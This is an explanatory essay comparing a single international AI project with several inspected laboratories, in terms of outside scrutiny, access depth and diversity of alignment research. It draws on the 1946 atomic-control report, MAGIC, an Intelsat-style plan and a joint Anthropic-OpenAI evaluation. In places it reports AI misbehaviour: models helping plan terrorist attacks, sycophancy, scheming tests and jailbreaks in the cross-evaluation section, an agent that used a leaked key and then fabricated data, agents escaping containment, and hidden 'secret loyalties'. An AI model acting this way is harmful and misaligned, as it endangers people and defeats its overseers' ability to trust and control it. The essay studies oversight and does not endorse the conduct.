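# Outside scrutiny and diversity of alignment research: one international AI project or many inspected laboratories

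## Two ways to control frontier AI, and who counts as an outsider

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies, mainly in the United States and China, build most of them. Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and of checking whether it does. This check is difficult, and a company that assesses its own system has a stake in the result, so it matters a lot who else can examine the system.

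Governments could control frontier AI in two broad ways. They could set up a single international project, meaning one body that several states own or govern and that alone may build frontier systems. Or they could let several separate developers keep building as inspected laboratories, under common rules and official inspection. No single project exists, and recent diplomacy has mostly been about testing and inspection. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before release and for assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to consider a new international body to verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. According to *Look to the Skies*, Regroup Playbook's overview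 of the rival proposals, OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority that could inspect AI systems and require audits, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The case for a single project starts from competition between companies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race in which companies want, or claim to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because a rival would overtake them. A single project, such as MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI, would remove this competition. The same paper also mentions the danger that a successful project could become powerful relative to any one of its member states.

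The two designs differ in who builds frontier AI, since many laboratories can still answer to one inspectorate. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* covers the separate question of whether the world should have one central regulator. It also warns that locking in a badly designed central body may turn out worse than keeping a patchwork of institutions, and that warning applies to both designs.

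### The argument of 1946

The dispute is older than AI. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study safeguards for atomic energy. The committee handed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. A little over seven weeks later Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

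They had started with inspection, as nearly everyone did at the time. Countries would promise not to build bombs, each would go on developing atomic energy for itself, and international inspectors would catch violations. The five concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough. Atomic power and atomic bombs shared most of the same plants and materials, so every national programme would look to its neighbours like a possible weapons programme, and the resulting rivalry would overwhelm any system of policing.

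For AI, the most important part of the argument is about what inspectors know. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard and colleagues argued that the controlling organisation must be as thoroughly informed about the operations "as are the operators themselves". Inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. A body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. Hiring would not solve this, because the report predicted that policing alone would neither attract nor keep the scientists the body needed. Barnard and colleagues concluded that the organisation guarding the technology must also develop it.

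They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It alone would mine uranium and thorium, run the plants that make bomb material, and do research on atomic explosives. Violations would be easier to detect, because such a mine or plant in anyone else's hands would be illegal whatever its stated purpose.

The plan left much outside the Authority's monopoly. Nations, universities and companies could do any research except on explosives, and the Authority was supposed to encourage this. They could also run small research reactors under licence. The five thought it unwise to exclude outside experts even from the dangerous work, and wanted them to know about it and take part in it. A United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority roughly as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. Under the chapter on the Authority's organisation,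 the nations of the world had to be "thoroughly informed at all times" about its operations, and nothing was to be centralised more than security required. Once the plan was in full operation, there would be no secrets left about atomic energy.

That last promise would have applied only at the end of a long transition. Until then the United States would release its knowledge in stages, and Acheson's committee expected it to release knowledge of how to build the bomb last. The plan never took effect, so nobody found out whether a real Authority would have stayed so open.

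The point about knowledge carries over fairly well to AI, since an inspectorate that never trains a frontier model may well fall behind the people who do. The physical side carries over badly. Barnard and colleagues could draw a line around the dangerous work because every route to a bomb ran through uranium, which is rare enough to track. AI is software that people can copy, modify and send across borders, an objection that Regroup Playbook raises against nuclear-style verification in general. A university in the 1946 plan could study radioactive tracers without holding a bomb's worth of plutonium, but an alignment researcher who wants to know how the most capable model behaves needs that model or something close to it. A monopoly on frontier systems would therefore also cover a large share of alignment research, unless the project deliberately let outsiders in.

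### Inspectors, reviewers, the public and staff

"Outsiders" is too loose a word here because it covers three groups with different access. An inspector is an official with a legal right of entry, who usually reports in confidence to a government or a treaty body. An outside reviewer is a researcher or auditor who neither works for the developer nor holds official powers over it. Reviewers often need the developer's consent to get in, and the terms of that consent determine what they can publish. Some reviewers, called embedded evaluators, now work inside a developer for months with access to internal systems. Regroup Playbook notes that frontier laboratories have begun to grant independent evaluators staff-level access. The public, here including most academics and journalists, sees what the other two groups are free to release.

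Staff who disclose differ from all of these people because they are already inside and can see at least part of the work without anyone's permission. They need a lawful way to report what they know to someone who can act on it.

A laboratory can be open to one of these groups and closed to the rest, as Los Alamos was in early 1946. Lilienthal's board visited it and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and by its own account had "unlimited access" to every fact that bore on its task. For security reasons, the board left out some of the facts behind its findings when it published them, and it assured readers that the remainder was enough for a useful appraisal. It may have been, but a university physicist who doubted it had no way to check. The board's five members were consultants and not inspectors in the strict sense, but like inspectors they had a government's permission to enter and a limit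 on what they could disclose.

Arrangements for AI are developing in a similar way. In November 2026, a group of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed independent assessments of AI models in a joint appeal from Paris. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the non-sensitive results would go into a public directory; presumably the sensitive ones would not. The assessments are meant to cover loss of control, and those results could easily be classed as sensitive. So a claim that a laboratory is "open to scrutiny" means little unless it specifies who gets access and what they may disclose.

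### How deep the access goes

People who are given access can see very different amounts. Black-box access only lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Deep access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour), the training data, internal records or the staff themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) divides deep access into "white-box" access, which covers the system's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed it.

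Suppose a reviewer is worried that a model will help users break into computer networks. With black-box access, the reviewer can try thousands of wordings to test whether the released model refuses such requests. But the reviewer can't find out from queries whether the developer's staff saw the model comply in tests before release, or who then decided to release it. The reviewer might learn this from incident reports and decision logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, lists both among the records auditors should be able to read, along with meeting notes and internal risk assessments.

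Black-box access is still worth having. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. This evidence is easy to gather, since anyone can query a model repeatedly, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A reviewer with the weights can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internals, and retrain it to see what abilities surface. Because the two kinds of access differ so much, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had. Otherwise, a press release can make a clean result from a black-box test look the same as one from a full examination.

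Giving auditors deeper access creates greater security risks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that commercially valuable or security-critical material could be leaked, stolen or sabotaged. Companies and states both face this problem. It would presumably be most serious for a single international project, since part of the reason for having one is to keep frontier models out of everyone else's hands.

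### Institutions and research agendas

Nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than its makers, and researchers disagree about which approaches to pursue. A research agenda is a line of alignment work with its own assumptions and methods. One group may try to infer a model's intentions from its internal computations. Another may assume that the model cannot be trusted and design restrictions that hold even if the model tries to get around them. Research pluralism means that several such agendas are pursued at once by groups that can independently fund their work, publish and disagree.

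Having more institutions does not necessarily mean having more research agendas. Five companies that hire from the same universities and copy each other's techniques may all share one agenda, while a single organisation could in principle pursue several. The alternative to a single project is also probably only a handful of builders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that start-ups, universities and open-source groups will drop out if the cost of frontier training reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

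Oppenheimer (1947) had a plan for keeping variety inside a single institution. In testimony to a United Nations committee, which he published as *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, he proposed that the atomic agency run about half a dozen large laboratories of its own. The agency would have a monopoly on atomic explosives and on reactor work with large amounts of potentially explosive material, and possibly on the use of radioactive products as poisons. Others could compete with it in every other field. The agency would also provide smaller "facility" laboratories, where any competent scientist could bring his own experiment as long as it would not cause an explosion.

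He wanted separate laboratories because, he told the committee, planned development and free inquiry do not mix well, and a laboratory that tries to do both soon does only one. His example was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who came to Los Alamos some time after its founding and was somewhat horrified to discover that the people there were actually interested in developing atomic weapons. This is one anecdote from a wartime laboratory with a deadline, but it suggests that one institution can house many agendas more often in principle than in practice.

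Current plans tend to leave this open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions on AI policy, includes the question of whether a centralised American project would contain several distinct AI projects or be one mega-project. A joint European laboratory illustrates how the answer may be decided. France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other states launched it in December 2026 with over a billion euros in announced resources, and it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It will have no monopoly, so it is not a single international project in the sense used above. Still, one management will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens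 lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, and the founders have yet to fix the terms on which it will publish results and models. The number of research agendas the laboratory supports will depend on those choices.

The comparison between a single project and inspected laboratories therefore depends on who can check the work and how many approaches get a serious try. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other, because checking takes access, while trying an approach takes money, computing power and the authority to go ahead. An auditor who has read every log may be able to confirm that a developer's method does what the developer claims, but have no means of testing a better one. A sealed international project might pay three rival teams to try different approaches to alignment, but nobody outside could judge which of them had succeeded. Several companies might open their records to every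 qualified reviewer, yet all rely on the same technique.

Access does increase the variety of research over time, and Oppenheimer thought this was the decisive argument for openness. People read about a problem, get excited, have an idea and ask to work on it. They can only do this if they have the information "before there is any foreseeable chance that they will make good use" of it. A project that admitted only reviewers who could show in advance why they needed the information might pass every audit and still never hear from people whose ideas would have come from seeing it.

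## The case for a single secure international project

Supporters of a single project mostly defend it as a way to end the race between companies, but they can also argue that it would make frontier AI easier to scrutinise. A company that finds a better way to train or test its models has good reason to hide it, because a rival could use it. A monopoly would not have this reason for secrecy. Alignment researchers who now work for competing companies would share an employer and could compare all their results, including failed experiments. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) imagines leading scientists from every member country working on the safety of advanced AI in one institution.

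Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress, predicts that the project's member countries would insist on checks and balances because each would fear losing power to the others. The author adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them.

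With a single project, inspectors would have only one organisation to examine and time to do it properly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that few people have expertise in both AI and auditing, and several laboratories would have to share them. A company that stops work for a three-month audit may lose its lead, but a project without competitors would only be delayed. She also thinks a single government project could set one standard for when to pause, without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it.

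The point about time is probably the strongest, as long as the monopoly holds. It would be weaker for a purely American project, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of being overtaken by adversaries. The point about trade secrets is true but adds little to the case, because a single project would have a security reason to withhold much of what a company withholds for profit. How much outsiders could see would depend on the project's rules.

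### MAGIC's secrecy rules

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual work. They suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Miotti equates this limit roughly with the size of ChatGPT. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs, and would later restrict the supply of advanced chips.

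This limit would also apply to alignment researchers outside MAGIC, so they would work mostly on weaker models than the ones people were worried about. Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to keep working on basic problems, such as how to read a model's internal computations or prove that a system will stay within set bounds. In some versions of the plan, MAGIC would lend out computing power through a "compute bank" and monitor its use.

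MAGIC's own computers would have no connection to the internet, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each person would receive only the information their task required. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues propose these measures because someone might misuse a powerful model, steal it or leak it by accident, and even a model designed to be safe could do harm in the wrong hands. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy can work, since the US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946 even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak.

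MAGIC would vet its research thoroughly before sharing it with any other researchers, including those from member countries. Suppose its scientists found a way to get a current model's abilities from a much smaller one, so that there was less opaque machinery to worry about. This would be a safety result, but anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and get something far more capable.

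Companies have this problem too, but a monopoly makes it worse. The ban on outside training limits how many calculations a training run can use, so publishing a more efficient method would help people build dangerous systems while staying below the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall as methods improved. A single project would have a stronger security reason than companies do to keep alignment research private, even though it would no longer have a commercial one.

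Compartments also conflict with the hope that all alignment staff could share results. A researcher might never hear that a model elsewhere in the project had misbehaved in exactly the way she was studying. MAGIC could perhaps restrict access to the models and let safety findings circulate freely among its staff, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss this. They also don't mention any exception to the non-disclosure agreements for someone who wants to report a danger. Former employees would normally be among the best-qualified outside reviewers, but they would risk prison for discussing what they had seen at MAGIC, and the non-compete clause might bar them from reviewing anyone else's work.

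Member governments might not see much either. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that including many countries may conflict with security, and they suggest that many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. They think countries would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. This may be right, but most members would then lack the access they need to do the checking that their distrust of each other is supposed to produce.

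Hausenloy and colleagues admit that "centralization and suppression of AI safety research" could be inefficient and limit innovation, and that a variety of approaches and research groups would probably make faster progress. They mention a more flexible option, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though it would be harder to secure and control. This is a large concession, because the institution they propose exists to do safety research. Their plan is still justified if the ban slows dangerous development by more than centralisation slows alignment. Suppose many laboratories could solve alignment in ten years and MAGIC needed twenty. MAGIC would still be the safer choice if the ban lasted thirty years, but the worse one if the ban collapsed after twelve. Hausenloy and colleagues don't assess whether the ban is politically feasible, so they give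 no way to tell which case is more likely.

In *Taking control*, Miotti says MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but he asks for less outside checking of MAGIC than of companies. Companies that trained fairly large models below MAGIC's limit would have to give government inspectors evidence of safety to audit and verify. MAGIC could go ahead with more powerful systems once its own researchers and world leaders found the evidence compelling. Miotti also recommends whistleblower protection and government audits of AI facilities, but as part of each country's monitoring of its AI developers. A charter for MAGIC could still add similar rules, because his draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), commits states only to negotiate in good faith over an international organisation.

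Miotti's emphasis has since changed. In September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. Superintelligence here means AI that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argued that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide prohibition could prevent extinction. His reason, which he gave in June 2026 in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, was that no technical method of controlling such systems was in sight.

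This doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 plan, under which MAGIC would stop building whenever it could not prove its models safe. But supporters of a single project can no longer cite Miotti without qualification. Under a prohibition, there would be no superintelligence project for outsiders to examine, and inspectors would mainly check that nobody was running one in secret.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

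The Forethought note proposes a more commercial institution, modelled on Intelsat. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. The AI version would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share sensitive information with each other, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but only countries would vote.

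The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that respected the rules would receive 10 per cent, leaving 23 per cent for sale to later members. The project would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train models above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Outside alignment researchers could therefore train far larger models than MAGIC would allow.

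Distrust between members could lead them to build checks into the project. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant mainly to stop the United States from taking over the system once it had been built. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a similar reason for involving several governments: if one became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

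Intelsat's history gives this argument some support, because weaker members obtained both information and votes from a dominant partner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. Members also had free access to all inventions, technical data and information. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the American share of the vote could not exceed 40 per cent, and COMSAT, the American company managing the system, gave up that role by 1979.

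They were asking for satellite designs, though, which are much less dangerous to share than the weights of a frontier model. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one commenter suggested that an AGI version could share only some kinds of information and give the founders encrypted pieces of the weights. Holding a piece would let a government block others from using the model, but it wouldn't show the government how the model behaves. The shutdown switch has the same weakness, since a minister would need to know how the model is behaving to decide when to use it. Governments might therefore demand places for their own experts inside the project. That would improve scrutiny, but the draft treaty attached to the note doesn't provide for it.

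The draft treaty gives outside reviewers no right to enter, read records or publish. A few of its clauses could still affect them:

- It defines a safe model partly as one that has undergone extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control of it, without specifying who does the testing.
- Development would follow a "responsible scaling policy", meaning rules that tie further development to safety conditions. Members with two-thirds of the votes would have to agree on it. They could write in a role for outside evaluators, or leave them out.
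- The same majority could release a model's weights, which would let any capable researcher study that model in depth.
- Non-member countries in good standing could buy access to models that the project chose to offer. This would be black-box access, and the project would decide which models to include.

Member governments would influence decisions and share in the profits, but the draft doesn't give them the general right to technical information that Intelsat's members had.

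The voting rules make it harder to fill these gaps later. Letting in outside reviewers is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so it would presumably need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. The United States could also block any major decision. The allies' power to insist on scrutiny depends heavily on which version of the rule for major decisions they sign. The note's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members, or at least six of the nine. The treaty text leaves out the condition about founders, so the United States could ignore its founding allies and seek the roughly 15 per cent of the votes it lacked from countries that had joined later.

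Companies might also continue to keep trade secrets. The project would own the intellectual property it produces, but its members could vote to transfer it to private companies. Choosing which company builds the system is another major decision, and companies that hope to win the next contract have reason to hide their methods from each other.

The author intends the arrangement to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat's partners improved their position when they negotiated permanent terms. Partners in an AGI project might find this much harder, because *AGI and World Government* warns that after a large enough leap in AI the first project could become a de facto world government. By default, its governing board would have ultimate authority over the AI's behaviour, so it would be best to secure a right of access before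 the project succeeds.

The author is unsure about the idea and lists reduced innovation and the abuse of concentrated power among its disadvantages compared with regulated private companies. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having become more hesitant since first writing the note, for two reasons. To the author, a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips, now seems more likely to be fairly mild, and ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

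Both doubts weaken the argument from time. The author valued a monopoly largely because it could pause for a few months at the most dangerous moment, which matters less if progress stays gradual or if companies have to make their models reliable to sell them. The second doubt is easier to dispute. Miotti points to the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of containment and into another company, even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent that.

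### Oversight from inside the project

A closed project could still appoint people to examine it from within. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a way to do this in a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Under her proposal, a civilian-led board of technical experts would make safety decisions. Congress would give the board legal power to allow or forbid large training runs and certain internal uses of a model. Board members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff.

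At several points, the project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. These points could include the start of training, the end of its first stage, the first use of the model by staff, and any later decision to give the model more data, computing power or access to other systems. The board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. This would give it more power than the safety board that now oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but may reject.

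An internal audit team below the board, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the alignment methods might fail. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this team from the risk managers because the managers' judgements about which risks are worth taking could distort the estimates.

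Staff could take safety concerns to a dissent channel, where reviewers would have to try to resolve the dispute, not just record it. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. The channel would be modeled on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

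This board would in some ways be better than outside review because, unlike outside reviewers, it could refuse permission for a training run, and it could see nearly everything on site before deciding. Some of its members could come from independent organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models, or Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. A well-staffed board would answer the worry that nobody with authority will look at the evidence in time.

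Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often deterred staff from using existing dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. The government's Office of Special Counsel calls legal protection for people who use these channels "untested". The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but someone worried about an AI system may not be able to prove such a danger. She would change the standard to a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Without strong safeguards, she expects the project's incentives to favour people whose assessments of risk are less cautious.

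Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a project following her rules would have to pause. If the board did not insist on a pause, it would be judging incomplete safety cases, which is when a second opinion from people with different assumptions would be most useful. The board, the auditors and the risk team would all depend on evidence from the same laboratory, and she notes that the project may already have drafted many or most of the staff of today's AI companies. Each research agenda would have its own team, but the project would choose the agendas, so a researcher with an idea outside them would still need to interest someone inside the project.

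Internal reviewers can't do much to convince people outside the project, either. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Department's inspector general could cover part of the project and report to Congress twice a year. The reports would become public within 60 days, except for material that might threaten national security. For a frontier model, this exception could cover most of what an alignment researcher would want to know, so the public would have to trust the board's judgement without a way to check it.

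An international project would have even more trouble securing independent review, because her reviewers get much of their independence from the American state. Congress would create the board, the President and the Senate might appoint its members, as they do for the nuclear commission, and federal law lets inspectors general demand documents. An international project would have no parliament or inspector general above it unless the member states created one. The MAGIC paper and Forethought's draft treaty provide for neither. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 did put a United Nations body above the atomic authority.

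## The case for many inspected laboratories

Competing laboratories can check one another without waiting for a treaty to create a supervisor. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which asks what would change if one project replaced the several western companies now trying to build AGI. They think fewer outsiders would then have both the technical expertise to expose malpractice and an incentive to do so. An engineer at a rival company knows how frontier models are trained and can recognize a shortcut, and her employer gains if the public hears about it.

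Hadshar and Davidson also expect companies to compete on safety to some extent. A company may publish technical safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, and it may build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which systems are safer. Outside alignment researchers can use the published work whatever the company's motive. Hadshar and Davidson don't claim to know whether this "race to the top" would outweigh the race to cut corners.

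Their most worrying example is a model with a secret loyalty, which covertly serves whoever controls its training. They think a single project could probably install such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts could find it. They also expect one project to become more closely entangled with the US government than several would. With several projects, officials who wanted to suppress a finding would have to silence several companies with different owners and lawyers.

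A single project could adopt checks such as broad transparency about its models' abilities and its risk analyses. Hadshar and Davidson object that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A monopoly that stopped publishing its risk analyses would lose no customers to a more open rival. This is a good point, but competition only protects openness that is profitable. A company has no commercial reason to publish a result that embarrasses it, so the public depends on a rival finding the same thing.

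Their Forethought paper is a rough research note about western projects, and in practice mostly about an American one. They call it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess, which they also call very uncertain, is that it would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if regulation can't restrain a race between companies, or if only a single project can protect its models from theft. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either design matters more than the choice between the designs.

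The member governments of an international project would have a motive to expose malpractice because they distrust each other. But if the project employed nearly everyone who knew how to train a frontier model, those governments might no longer have the expertise to do so.

### Companies under government rules

A rival can embarrass a company but can't order it to stop, so this design also needs a government. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. The host government would set safety standards, monitor compliance and, if necessary, halt a company's development until it met them. Foreign governments could buy voting shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. Bostrom thinks this model would be much quicker to set up than a new treaty organisation because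 it roughly resembles the present situation.

Bostrom expects a company to be more transparent than a nationalised project run by the security services, because it operates within civil society and its laws. A stock market listing would help, since it brings disclosure requirements and whistleblower provisions. But he also cites these as reasons why AI companies have preferred to stay private, and he suggests ways to spare them the burden, including regulatory exemptions or a listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda. A government that followed those suggestions would give up much of the openness that makes a listed company attractive to outside reviewers.

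Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or many. Several companies would bring faster progress and cheaper products if AGI turns out to be an ordinary technology. If AGI might escape control, he thinks a single leader could be better, because that company would have more room to pause. His model supports private laboratories over a state project, but supporters of many laboratories need a further argument.

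One argument for inspection is that governments would need inspectors even if they built a joint laboratory. Bostrom considers a "CERN for AGI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and points out that competing companies would still exist alongside it. He doubts that any version feasible today would be big enough to gain a commanding lead. It would become a monopoly only if every capable country agreed to give up its own projects, and he finds the political will for that very questionable. Without such an agreement, the joint laboratory would be one more developer, and the companies would be no easier to examine than before. If countries did agree, someone would still have to check that nobody was breaking the agreement. Inspectors could start with the laboratories that already exist.

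There is a precedent for putting officials inside private companies. Bostrom notes that the US government stations its own employees at defence contractors' facilities to monitor production, quality and compliance. With several AI laboratories to inspect, an inspector could also ask why one company skips a pre-release test that the other four run. The inspector of a monopoly couldn't make that comparison. The inspectorate could learn current methods from each company and hire people who leave them, which partly answers the Acheson-Lilienthal worry that a body which only polices will soon know too little. It would still have to persuade good scientists to take the job. Bostrom also warns that an international agency modelled on the nuclear one could take years or decades to develop, and might be slow and technically weak even then.

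Outsiders can make comparisons too. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a non-profit's ranking of AI companies, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of external testers. Such a ranking gives companies a reason to let reviewers in. But xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades, and a non-profit's grades do not stop companies from training new models.

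### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. Each had what was in effect black-box access, sending requests to the other's models through the ordinary interface for software developers. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models, which would otherwise have blocked the tests.

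*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest part of the work, a version of Claude acted as an automated auditor. It invented unusual situations, played the user and produced thousands of long conversations. Claude then scored the conversations, and the researchers partly reviewed them by hand.

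In simulated tests of misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped users plan terrorist attacks on sporting events and gave recipes for improvised bombs, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily), and all of them sometimes went along with what looked like a user's delusions. On most of the tests, o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best public models. The summary groups o4-mini with o3, but a later passage groups it with the weaker models. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". Their criticism of GPT-4o is easier to believe because they also reported that another OpenAI model often matched or beat their own.

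OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning on than off.

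OpenAI treated Anthropic's findings mostly as confirmation. It had seen similar strengths in its reasoning models, and the weaknesses generally matched problems it was already working on. It did get some new kinds of test, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. The Anthropic team said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. So both companies got a useful second opinion, though it is hard to tell how much either would have missed without it.

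The tests had many technical problems. Bowman and colleagues had built their software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of the conversations. The team had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with the software, and couldn't use tests that require a model's private reasoning. OpenAI reused some prompts that its testers had developed against OpenAI's own models, and Claude may have weaknesses that those prompts don't reveal. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

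Better software also wouldn't fix another limit of the exercise, which is that both companies had agreed to it, chose which tests to run and exchanged results before publication. It shows that rivals can review each other cooperatively, but is little evidence of whether one would expose something the other wanted to hide. A rival with this kind of access would also miss much of what happens inside a company. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, OpenAI has disclosed that during training one of its agents used an exposed access key to try to fetch historical data and, when that failed, made the data up. Nobody testing the finished model from outside would have seen this happen.

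Experts were lukewarm about such arrangements before anyone tried them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 specialists about 50 possible safety practices. Scrutiny between laboratories had one of the lowest average scores, 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. About 15 per cent of those who answered disagreed with it and 18 per cent didn't know, while 98 per cent supported third-party audits.

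After the 2025 exercise, according to iAfrica, both companies said they planned to expand joint testing, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped it would become a "regular practice". But in its report, his own team expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and suggested that publishing test materials would reach more people.

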